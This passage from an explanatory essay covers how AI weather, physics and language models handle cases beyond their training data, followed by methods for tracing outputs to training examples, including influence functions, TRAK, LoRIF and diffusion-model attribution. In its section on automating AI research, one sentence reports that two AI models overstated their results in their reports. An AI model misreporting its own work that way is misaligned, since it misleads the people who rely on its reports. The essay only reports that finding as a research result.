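The AI ensembles also did better against readings from 5,778 weather stations, though by only 7% and 10% in forecasts three days ahead. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble did better in some comparisons. Comparison is difficult partly because researchers disagree about which records were broken. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the European Centre's analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both.

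Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles at temperatures further and further beyond the old records. Two days ahead, their scores for heat were 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble's at the record itself. At two standard deviations beyond it, they were 55–62% better. (The standard deviation here measures how much a place's monthly maximum varies from year to year.)

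The larger figures are less impressive than they look. Only 28 observations were that extreme, and WeatherNext 2's forecasts for them were 18% worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. The AI ensembles gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms than the physics-based ensemble, which had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. The results for wind were mixed, and one AI model did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout.

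These results are compatible with the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model trained on the whole world may not need to extrapolate to predict it. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation.

Current AI models also forecast cyclones well when their training data include strong ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the best AI ensemble forecast storm positions more accurately than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, though it still underestimated peak winds. Better training data may reduce this error. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database and predicts intensity better than a specialised regional model. The US National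 Hurricane Center has received its forecasts since June 2025.

Forecasters now have good reason to use an AI ensemble for a heatwave that breaks a local record. The case for using one is weaker for a cyclone stronger than any in the training data. The removal experiment covered only one fairly old model, but that model failed badly and without warning. For such a cyclone, it would be prudent to run a physics-based model as well and to take any large disagreement between the two seriously.

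### Orbits without gravity

Even FourCastNet's full version, which predicted the pressure in strong cyclones fairly well, got some of their physics wrong. Above the layer of air near the surface, the winds in a cyclone approximately satisfy

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here V is the wind speed around the storm, r the distance from its centre, Z the height at which the air has a given pressure, g the strength of gravity, and f a term for the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts did not satisfy this equation, whether or not the training data included strong storms.

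Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied this gap between prediction and physics in a simpler system. They simulated planets moving around stars and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in the training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. If it had already learned something equivalent to Newton's law,

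F = G × m₁m₂/r²

a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the other forces. Instead, its predictions were poor. When the team used a program to find the formula that best described them, it found different formulas for different samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's.

Tests with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Different sequences of moves in Othello can lead to the same board, so a model that had learned to represent the board should treat those sequences alike when it learns a new task. The models tested tended instead to group sequences by which moves were legal next, which is all the information needed to predict a legal move.

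Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them with gravity. A model can likewise predict a planet's orbit without using forces, by fitting an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continuing along it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that a transformer could learn either this approach or one based on forces, depending on its design.

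Liu and colleagues traced part of the earlier failure to how the model received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the model a separate symbol for each, so it had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. It learned the order only roughly, which made it hard to calculate the distance r in Newton's law. In small experiments, a model with 16 times as many bins needed about 25 times as much data to learn their order equally well.

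They therefore gave their model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to its training inputs so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions it could use. With a long history, the model learned to fit ellipses. With a short one, it learned to represent forces. This makes sense because, over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give the next position from just the last two:

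r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (Δt)² × GM × r(t)/|r(t)|³

where r(t) is the planet's position relative to the star, |r(t)| its distance, and M the star's mass.

Transformers can learn something like Newton's law, but the original model did not learn it from a training set of 20 billion symbols. Liu and colleagues succeeded partly because they knew which law they were looking for. Scientists studying an unknown law would not know how much history to give the model, and they could not tell from accurate predictions whether it had learned the law. The same difficulty arose with Efron's forests and genes. Freeborn argues that deep learning often yields a patchwork of locally reliable rules rather than a few general principles.

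The difference does not matter to someone who only wants to know where a planet will be next month. It would matter if the star suddenly lost half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit would then be moving at exactly escape speed, so under Newton's law it would leave. A model that continued the old orbit would predict another circle. Kutz and colleagues give the more practical example of the moon landing, which people could plan because they knew the law of gravitation.

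### How far a text is from the training data

With language models, it is less clear what counts as outside the training data. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, define extrapolation as prediction for text that does not occur in the training set. They measure how far a text x is from the training set 𝒳 by its distance to the nearest training text:

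d(x, 𝒳) = the smallest M(x, x′) for any x′ in 𝒳

M might, for example, count the positions at which two texts have different words.

By this definition, nearly every long prompt requires extrapolation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 words, and a training set of ten trillion words contains at most 10¹³ of them. Like the convex hull, this definition is of little use to a user, because language models often answer new prompts well. The number of words that differ between two prompts is also a poor measure of the distance between them. Replacing "now" with "not" can reverse the right answer, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word without affecting it.

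Cen and colleagues use this idea to improve extrapolation. Their method inserts synonyms at random places in a text before the model predicts the next word, during both training and use, so that an unfamiliar text may end up closer to a familiar one. In their experiments, this improved predictions for text outside the training set and had little effect on predictions for text inside it. They also prove that the method can help under certain conditions on the model or on how the text is altered.

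This was a controlled test of a training method, and the Othello experiments were controlled tests of small models. Neither measures how quickly the leading language models get worse as prompts become less familiar. To measure that, researchers would need to search the models' training data, which companies rarely publish, so researchers often rely on dates instead. A model should not have seen anything first published after its *training cut-off*, the date at which its training data end.

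### When the answer enters the training set

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

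This makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose an older model achieves 15% of the gain and a newer one 60%. The newer model may be more inventive, or its training data may have included the answer, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations. A test of invention based on a published discovery therefore stops working once that discovery is in the models' training data. Researchers can use a newer discovery instead, but it may be easier or harder, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

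In principle, they could do what the cyclone team did and remove the discovery from the training data. They would have to find every paper, blog post, translation and piece of code that described it, then retrain a leading model from scratch. Using an unpublished discovery would be much cheaper, as long as it could be kept secret.

The newer models' results also affect how we should interpret the older models' scores of 15% and 2%. If a model can know of a method and still fall short, part of the difficulty is making the method work, so those scores measure the ability to implement a method as well as to invent one.

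Efron's claim about prediction applies rather literally here. As the training set grew, a task that had required something new came to resemble a case in the data. A company that only wants a better training method has no reason to care whether the model remembered or invented it, since both kinds of method work equally well. The difference matters to people forecasting how fast AI could advance once it has used up existing human ideas.

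### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics can test whether a model performs beyond its training data, because no one has published the answers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) says the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

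People who say that AI models only interpolate have difficulty explaining these results. Some of the solutions might already have been in old papers, but it would be surprising if most were. A more plausible explanation, which may well be right, is that each step in the proofs resembles steps in the training data and only the combination is new. Much human mathematics could be described in the same way. If interpolation can solve open problems, then a model that only interpolates may still be able to make discoveries.

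The solutions are extrapolation in the sense that no training example paired these problems with their answers. Nobody has measured whether they also lie far from the training data in some learned representation. They are not extrapolation in the causal sense, because the rules of proof are the same for a new theorem as for an old one, and nothing anyone does with the theorem will change them. Mathematics therefore has no concept drift, and a model can go far beyond known results while relying on rules that its training data cover thoroughly.

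Mathematics also has the advantage that people can check the answers. It may take a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is correct. Proofs can also be easy to check. In the computer language Lean, a mathematician or an AI model writes a proof in such detail that a small program can check that every step follows from the ones before. The Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

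The checking program does not depend on the model's training data, so it works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar problems. A reliable checker makes even a low success rate useful. Suppose a model offers a convincing proof for each of 4,000 problems and is right about 372 of them. A reader who can't tell good proofs from bad ones should give each about a 9% chance of being right. With the checker, the reader can discard the 3,628 bad proofs and trust the other 372. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but this is usually much easier than checking a long proof.

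### When the difference matters

Being able to detect errors can matter more than avoiding extrapolation. Efron's prostate cancer forest was wrong for 2% of the men in a random test set and 24% of those with later ID numbers. If someone could catch 95% of its mistakes before they did any harm, only 1.2% of cases would end in an uncaught mistake even if every future case were like the later men. That is lower than the 2% error rate for familiar cases without checking.

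A check on a forecast has to come in time for people to act, and it must not fail in the same cases as the model. Tomorrow's weather will show whether today's forecast was right, but too late for anyone who should have left the coast. Comparing the forecast with a second AI model's may not help either, because Zhang and colleagues found that the AI weather models they tested tended to make errors on the same events.

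If errors are hard to detect, the next question is whether conditions will change. The law of gravitation will stay the same, but the climate is warming, so weather models will have to predict more heat beyond their local records. A model of hospital patients may be out of date as soon as the hospital buys a new scanner. Where change is gradual, regular retraining can add data from the new conditions, but it cannot prepare a model for the first storm of a new kind.

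People may also change the conditions a prediction was based on by acting on it. Cutting the number of X-rays, as in Cox's example, changes which patients have one, so the old records may be a poor guide to the results. Evacuating a city, however, has no effect on the hurricane, so the forecast only needs to be right about how storms normally behave.

Acting on a model's predictions can also make its errors harder to detect. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 newborns a 60% risk of dying without extra treatment, and doctors use its warning to save 50 of the 60 who would have died. The hospital's records will show only ten deaths among the 100 babies, so the model will look badly wrong. If the hospital retrains it on those records without including the treatment, the new version will predict a much lower risk for similar babies.

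## How a model's output is traced to training examples

By retraining FourCastNet without strong tropical storms, Sun and colleagues found out how much its forecasts owed to one group of training examples. Data attribution is the attempt to learn this for any output and any example. For a single example k, the quantity of interest is the *leave-one-out effect*,

effect of removing k = m(θ₋ₖ) − m(θ)

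Here θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, after training on all n examples, and θ₋ₖ stands for the parameters after training without example k. The function m gives the output we want to explain, such as a baby's predicted risk of death or the probability a language model assigns to a sentence.

### Similar examples and influential ones

It is tempting to search the training data for whatever looks most like the output. But similarity and influence can differ even in a regression with one input variable. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, illustrate the power of an outlier with points on the line y = 2x and one stray point at x = 5, y = 1.2. If there are four points on the line, a least-squares fit to all five predicts 4.24 at x = 3. We can remove each point in turn and fit the line again:

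| Point removed | New prediction at x = 3 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5.12 | +0.88 |
| (2, 4) | 4.24 | 0 |
| (3, 6) | 3.80 | −0.44 |
| (4, 8) | 3.23 | −1.01 |
| (5, 1.2) | 6.00 | +1.76 |

We are predicting the output at x = 3, but the stray point affects the prediction four times as much as the training point at x = 3. Removing the point at x = 2 changes nothing, because that point lies on the fitted line.

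Text can mislead in the same way. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on invented functions that each returned a constant value. They added documents worded like the test questions but describing other functions. Such a document looks like the source of an answer, but the model could not have learned the answer from it.

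Words shared between a model's output and its training passages are a better guide to the sources of its facts than of its style. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) compares two ways of ranking training passages. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks them by the words they share with the output. DABGO, the paper's own method, makes two versions of the model, one trained slightly towards the output and one slightly away from it, and ranks passages by how differently the two versions predict them. The researchers trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on literary books. They then trained each model for one more step on the top-ranked passages and measured the average percentage change in the probability of its original output.

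| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Books, top 1 | Books, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2 | 9 | 43 | 43 |
| BM25 | 159 | 68 | 76 | 104 |
| DABGO | 134 | 77 | 98 | 471 |

An extra training step shows the effect of training on a passage again, which is different from the effect of never training on it. Berdoz and colleagues therefore also ran a more direct, though very small, test in which they retrained the book model without the top passages for four texts. The retrained models predicted those texts worst when DABGO had chosen the passages to remove.

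### The influence function

We would have to train n more models to measure every leave-one-out effect directly. This is easy for a regression on 812 newborns but infeasible for a large language model. Hammoudeh and Lowd divide the alternatives into methods that retrain the model on selected subsets of the data and methods that use gradients, which describe how the model responds to small changes in its parameters.

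The oldest gradient method is the *influence function*, which comes from statistics. Training usually aims to minimise the average loss,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(θ)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts that example. At the minimum, the examples' pulls on the parameters cancel out. Removing example k upsets this balance, and the parameters settle in a slightly different place.

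To estimate the new place, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, subtract ε × ℓₖ from the average loss. When ε (epsilon) is 0, example k has its full weight, and when ε is 1/n, it has none. If the parameters move in proportion to ε over this short distance, then

m(θ₋ₖ) − m(θ) ≈ (1/n) × ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ

The gradient ∇ℓₖ has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss on example k changes with that parameter. The *Hessian*, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. In directions where it curves sharply, moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, so multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives a small movement. The last factor, ∇m, converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the output.

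The factor 1/n appears because each example contributes one nth of the average loss. If the other factors stay roughly constant as the training set grows, using ten times as many examples makes each example's effect about ten times smaller. This pattern is known as attribution decay.

The simplest case is a mean. Suppose the average birthweight in a sample is 2,900 grams, and one baby weighs 1,350. The mean is the θ that minimises the average of ½(yᵢ − θ)², for which H is 1 and ∇ℓₖ is θ − yₖ. The influence function therefore gives

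(mean − yₖ) / n

The formula for the exact effect has n − 1 where the influence function has n. In a sample of 25 babies, removing the light one raises the mean by 64.6 grams, and the influence function estimates 62 grams. In a sample of 10,000, the exact effect and the estimate both round to 0.155 grams.

The approximation is much worse for the regression above, where the stray point makes up a fifth of the data. The influence function estimates that removing the point will raise the prediction by 0.704, but the exact increase is 1.76. To correct the estimate, we divide it by 1 − h, where h is the point's *leverage*, the amount by which the fitted line rises at that point if its y value rises by 1. The stray point has a leverage of 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 0.704/0.4 = 1.76. In a large training set, most points have very little leverage, so the correction hardly matters.

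A more serious problem is that the usual derivation of the influence function assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training finds it, and neither is normally true of a neural network. *Unrolled differentiation* avoids this assumption by following the actual training run step by step and calculating how the final parameters would have changed if example k had counted slightly less at each step. It tends to be more accurate but requires more computation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that after long enough training its results approach those of the influence function, except for parameter changes in directions where the loss is flat. Their proof requires the run to reach a local minimum, which need not be the only one, and to meet several other conditions. In a small network, the correlation between the two methods' results reached about 90% late in training.

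### Datamodels

A linear *datamodel* estimates the effects of all the examples together from many retrainings. Researchers train models on random subsets of the training data, record what each model produces for the same input, and fit the equation

output after training on subset A ≈ w₀ + Σ wᵢ (summed over the examples i in A)

The weight wᵢ is the estimated contribution of example i. If 500 models trained with a certain document give the right answer an average probability of 70%, and 500 trained without it give 69%, the document's weight is about one percentage point.

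This method turns the rows of the original table into the columns of a new one. Each retrained model is a case, and each training example is a yes-or-no variable that records whether the example was in the subset used to train that model. Data attribution thus becomes variable attribution, usually with far more variables than cases. Efron's reasons for pessimism about numerous weak variables apply directly to datamodels, although he did not write about them.

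*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) handles the shortage of cases with a lasso-type penalty, which sets most of the weights to zero. Its largest experiment had 11.4 million training examples but only 1,000 subsets. To avoid retraining the model 1,000 times, the researchers learned small adjustments to one fixed model's internal activity, each meant to imitate the effect of training on one subset. If only s of the n training examples affect an output, the number of subsets needed to identify them is proportional to s × log(n/s). With the natural logarithm, that expression is about 617 when s is 50 and n is 11.4 million.

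The theory assumes that only a few training examples affect a given output. If an output depends slightly on each of a million documents, 1,000 measurements are not enough to recover the million weights. Efron's lasso may have predicted prostate cancer poorly for a similar reason.

A datamodel also assumes that the effect of a group of training examples is the sum of their individual effects. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples generally influence a prediction as a group, and that the group's effect can be much larger than that sum. A datamodel can therefore predict the effect of removing a random half of the data but be wrong about the effect of removing one group of closely related examples.

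### TRAK and compressed gradients

TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates these effects from a few trained models. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analyse its three approximations. TRAK first treats the model's output as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values, which turns the problem into something like a regression. It then compresses each gradient from d numbers, one per parameter, to k random combinations of them. Finally, it applies a leave-one-out formula for regressions, which in its simpler form is

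effect of removing i ≈ ℓ′ᵢ × φₙₑwᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ

φᵢ (phi) is the compressed gradient of the model's output for training example i, φₙₑw is the compressed gradient for the new case, and Φ is a table of the compressed gradients for all the training examples. ℓ′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss on example i changes with the model's output for it. ΦᵀΦ, which has only k rows and columns, replaces the Hessian. Because it is a sum over the examples rather than an average, the formula needs no separate factor of 1/n. The full formula also divides by a leverage term like the one in the five-point regression.

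Tong and colleagues proved that the leverage formula adds little error, but the linear approximation can cause an error as large as the effect itself. (Their main theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training examples.) TRAK's exact ranking is therefore unreliable, but its scores can still separate strong effects from weak ones if the gradients are not compressed too much. Compression shrinks strong effects by a factor of about k/d but weak ones by only √(k/d), so the two become harder to tell apart.

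A simulation with 200 parameters demonstrated this by comparing each training case's strong effect on the prediction for that same case with its weak effect on the prediction for an unrelated new case. The ratio below is the 5th percentile of the strong effects divided by the 95th percentile of the weak ones. When it is less than 1, the two groups overlap substantially.

| | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True effects | 1.66 |
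| TRAK, 150 dimensions | 1.42 |
| TRAK, 100 dimensions | 1.11 |
| TRAK, 50 dimensions | 0.89 |
| TRAK, 20 dimensions | 0.42 |

Researchers have to compress much further when the model is large. The full Hessian of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, would have about 15 quadrillion entries. Even compressed gradients take up a lot of space when there are millions of training examples. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier method called LoGRA on Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters. LoGRA kept one number for every 262,144 in a gradient, but the compressed gradients for 3.8 million examples still filled 1,815 gibibytes.

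LoRIF stores each compressed gradient as the product of two much smaller tables. It could therefore start from 64 times as many numbers per gradient as LoGRA and still use less storage, 1,335 gibibytes. LoRIF's developers scored both methods by giving the model one more training step on the top-ranked examples and measuring how much the probability of its output rose. LoRIF scored 0.39% and LoGRA 0.18%, so some of LoGRA's weakness came from its compression and not from a lack of influential examples.

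### Scoring the methods

The usual test of an attribution method is the *linear datamodelling score* (LDS), which measures how well the method predicts the results of retraining on random subsets of the training set. Li and colleagues calculated it for GPT-2 Small with 232,585 passages from Wikipedia. They drew 100 random halves of the training set, trained five models on each half, and averaged the five losses on each of 487 test passages. To get the method's predictions, they added up its scores for the examples in each half.

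The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results, averaged over the test passages. If a method ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and retraining gives the ranking 1, 3, 2, 4, the rank correlation is 0.8.

| Method | What it uses | LDS | Time to score all 487 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | Similarity of the model's internal representations | 0.01 | 0.15 seconds |
| GradDot | Compressed gradients, without a Hessian | 0.06 | 3.5 minutes |
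| LoGRA | Compressed gradients and an approximate Hessian | 0.31 | 3.5 minutes |
| LoRIF | The same, with more compact storage | 0.34 | 4.8 minutes |
| EK-FAC | Uncompressed gradients and an approximate Hessian | 0.39 | 20 hours |

RepSim finds passages that the model represents similarly, and its score was close to zero. This is good evidence that similarity and influence differ in language models as well as in regressions. GradDot's low score suggests that the Hessian is worth approximating, even crudely.

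The LDS only compares rankings, so multiplying all of a method's predictions by 1,000 leaves the score unchanged. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that influence functions with approximate Hessians often get the size of an effect badly wrong even when their rankings are good. A high LDS is therefore not enough for someone who needs to know how large an effect is, for instance to decide how much to pay for a document.

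The score also reflects only the average result of retraining. In one small regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the retrained networks disagree much more with each other. They also ranked 20 random subsets of a data set by how much removing each one changed the average output, and by how much it changed the variance. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the top tenth of the two rankings overlapped by 11%, compared with 10% expected by chance.

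Finally, removing half of the data is very different from removing one example. A method that recognises only broad topics might do well on halves but be unable to choose between two documents on the same topic. The LDS also requires hundreds of retrainings, so Li and colleagues could not calculate it for models with 7 billion or 70 billion parameters. They instead used an extra training step, which takes little compute and, for GPT-2 Small, ranked the gradient methods much as the LDS did. It is hard to check whether this also holds for the larger models without the retraining that the step was meant to avoid.

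### Noise between training runs

Neural network training starts from random parameters and processes the examples in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. If we remove one document, retrain once and see a change in the output, this randomness may have caused the change, not the document's removal.

We can reduce the noise by averaging over many training runs, but the compute required rises steeply with the size of the training set. Suppose the probability of some answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and removing one document lowers it by half a point on average. To measure this effect with a standard error of a quarter of a point, we need 800 runs with the document and 800 without it. If the training set grows tenfold, and the effect shrinks to a tenth while the noise stays the same, we need 100 times as many runs to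 measure the effect with the same relative precision. Each run also takes about ten times as much compute, so the total rises about a thousandfold.

Some researchers had concluded from poor results that influence functions could not predict the effects of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the leave-one-out test is "not broken, just noisy". They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, retrained it with single examples removed, and compared the actual changes in one prediction with those expected from unrolled differentiation. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of runs for each removal.

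The estimates were good, but the retraining results used to check them were too noisy to show it. The experiment used one small network and a method that requires more computation than the influence function, but it shows that a noisy test can produce a correlation near zero even when the estimates are good.

Li and colleagues ran a similar check on a language model. They trained GPT-2 Small on a set of 1,024 passages and on 50 smaller sets, each missing a different one of 50 randomly chosen passages. They did this with each of 50 random seeds, for 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs. Within each seed, every run had the same starting parameters and order of examples, which removed much of the noise. The average rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA.

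These correlations are far above zero, so single passages had effects that both methods could partly predict. The correlations are also far below 1, and it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the methods. If half the variation in the measured effects were still noise, even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about √0.5, or 0.71. More seeds would help settle this. The training set was also so small that each passage's share of it was over 200 times larger than in the full collection of 232,585 passages.

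For the full collection, Li and colleagues removed groups of passages instead. They measured the effect by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Removing the 128 passages that LoRIF ranked highest for a test passage raised that passage's perplexity by 0.87 on average, while removing the 128 it ranked lowest reduced it by 0.07. The averages cover only ten test passages, but removing 128 well-chosen passages out of 232,585 evidently had a detectable effect after retraining.

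### A benchmark with invented facts

A method can also be tested on facts whose sources are known. In the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, Yu and colleagues trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on facts they had made up, so the model could have learned them only from the training documents. They varied the number of documents that stated each fact in different words. If there are N documents for a fact, a method's *recall* is the share of them that appear among its N top-ranked documents.

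As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall for the invented functions fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding misleading documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. BM25 did well throughout because the invented functions had distinctive names.

Yu and colleagues found two faults in how the methods calculated their scores, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that repetition makes sources untraceable. One fault was that the methods normally average a document's score over all its tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. Only a few tokens state the fact, so the rest dilute their contribution.

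The other fault concerned the loss. Language models normally train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Yu and colleagues replaced it in the attribution calculation with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The two gradients are related by

∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) × ∇(negative log-odds)

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 99%, the cross-entropy gradient at that token's logit is only about a hundredth of what it would be if the probability were near zero. Once the model has learned a fact well, the tokens that state it therefore contribute almost nothing to a gradient-based trace. Repetition probably makes this worse, since a model should predict a fact more confidently when it appears in 50 documents.

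Correcting both faults made a dramatic difference to GradDot. These are its recall figures with 50 documents per fact and the misleading documents included:

| | Cross-entropy | Negative log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Ten highest-scoring tokens | 0.30 | 1.00 |

There were 50 facts and 5,000 documents, half real and half misleading, so random guessing would achieve a recall of 0.01. Together, the two corrections raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

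Yu and colleagues also tested the change of loss by retraining, using an existing benchmark of real facts. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest and measured how far the retrained model's accuracy fell. For TRAK, at the largest number of removals, the fall increased from 8% to 40% with the new loss, which showed that the corrected scores had found documents the model depended on.

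However, recall counts the documents that state a fact, whether or not removing any one of them would change the answer, so it does not measure leave-one-out effects. If 50 documents teach the same fact, a method could correctly estimate that each has almost no effect on its own, and the benchmark would score this as a failure. GradDot's perfect recall in the table means that it identified all the documents that supported the answer, but does not show that the answer depended on any particular one.

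### Errors that better methods could remove

We can tell a failure of measurement from a real absence of influence by asking what would happen if we could retrain the model as many times as we liked. The near-zero correlation for concrete would disappear, because we could average over enough runs. We wouldn't need TRAK, so the errors from its linear approximation and compressed gradients wouldn't matter. Changing the loss and the way the tokens' scores were combined fixed GradDot's failure on the invented facts without requiring more computing power.

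Even with unlimited retraining, the effects of individual training examples would stay the same size. One light baby among 10,000 changes the mean birthweight by 0.155 grams. We can calculate this effect exactly, with no noise from training, so a better method would not find a larger one.

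## Whether an output can have no responsible training example

Removing one baby from a sample of 10,000 slightly changes the mean birthweight. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, published in Nature Communications in August 2026, the computer scientists Zheng Dai and David Gifford argue that a picture from a large image generator, by contrast, often depends on no particular training example. They found that with enough training data, they could usually remove any single image, or every image by any one artist, and still get practically the same picture. *When AI art has no author* (2026), an account of the study from their university, MIT, says the pictures can't be traced because the connection has disappeared, not because the tools for finding it are inadequate.

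### Removing an image without retraining

A *diffusion model* makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. At each step, a neural network estimates which part of the current image is noise. To measure each training photograph's leave-one-out effect on a picture, researchers would normally have to retrain the model without that photograph, then make the picture again from the same starting noise.

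In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, the preprint that introduced the method, Dai and Gifford (2024) avoid this by building an *ensemble*, a generator that averages the noise estimates of several networks. Each network, or component, trains on a different part of the data. To remove a photograph, they switch off every component trained on it and average the others' estimates.

If each photograph went to only one component, switching that component off would remove thousands of other photographs too. Dai and Gifford therefore give every photograph its own code, which determines the components that see it. Here is a small version, with four components and six photographs:

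| Photograph | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | – | – |
| B | yes | – | yes | – |
| C | yes | – | – | yes |
| D | – | yes | yes | – |
| E | – | yes | – | yes |
| F | – | – | yes | yes |

To remove A, we switch off components 1 and 2. Component 3 was trained on B, D and F, and component 4 on C, E and F, so A is the only photograph missing. This works for any photograph because each is assigned to the same number of components and no two have the same code. B would disappear along with A only if both of B's components were also A's, and then their codes would be identical.

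A few components provide enough codes for a large training set. If there are 22 components and each photograph is used to train 11 of them, there are 705,432 possible codes. Most of the ensembles in the preprint had 22 components, each trained on about half the data.

Dai and Gifford measure how much any removal can matter by the *counterfactual radius*:

radius = the largest distance(y, y₋ₛ) for any source s

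Here y is the original picture, and y₋ₛ is the picture the ensemble makes from the same noise without source s. A source may be a single image or all the images with the same origin, such as one artist. If the radius is zero, removing any source leaves the picture unchanged, and the picture is called *unattributable*.

Removing one photograph switches off half the components, which might change the picture even if the photograph had no influence. A large radius is therefore weak evidence that some photograph mattered, while a small radius is much better evidence that none was needed, because for each photograph, a generator trained without it made almost the same picture.

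### How the largest effect shrinks

The journal study used 24 ensembles, with training sets of 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections. The preprint describes 23 of a similar kind, including these:

| Collection | Training images | Each removal takes out | Possible removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 256 to 8,192 | One image | 256 to 8,192 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 500 or 50,000 | One image | 500 or 50,000 |
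| CelebA (celebrities) | 162,770 | All photographs of one person | 8,192 |
| MetFaces (faces in art) | 1,336 | All works by one artist | 744 |
| ArtBench (paintings) | 50,000 | All works by one artist | 2,108 |

The average radius shrank as an inverse power of the number of training images, n:

radius ≈ c × n^(−a)

where c and a are positive constants. If a were ½, for example, 100 times as many images would make the radius a tenth as large. This is attribution decay. The influence function's factor of 1/n already suggested that a typical example would matter less in a larger training set. But the radius measures the example that matters most, which might have been an exception.

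*Can AI images be traced back to their sources* (Melcher, 2026), an analysis for the image-licensing trade, describes two pictures from the journal study. The first came from an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks. Its closest match among them was a painting from the 1400s that may be by Robert Campin or by Rogier van der Weyden. The picture changed substantially when the researchers took all of Campin's works out of the training set. The second came from an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks. Its closest match was by Thomas Jones, and removing all of his work left the picture essentially unchanged.

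Similarity became a worse guide to influence as the training set grew. Dai and Gifford looked up the training image most like each output. Removing that image had an unusually large effect in small training sets, but not in large ones. They report a false attribution rate, which is the share of these matches that were not the real cause by their test. According to Melcher, this rate rises towards 100%.

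Only a few pictures had a radius of exactly zero. To look for them, Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on digits whose pixels were either black or white, which ruled out slight changes in shade. They divided the 59,984 training images into 190 groups and removed each group in turn. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed identical whichever group was removed. For colour pictures, they count an output as nearly unattributable if its radius is below a threshold chosen so that nobody would notice the difference.

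They also extended the power law to a training set of 100 million images, about 600 times the size of their largest, and predicted changes far too small to see. Commercial image generators learn from roughly a billion images, and nobody has measured the curve at that size.

### Checks and limits
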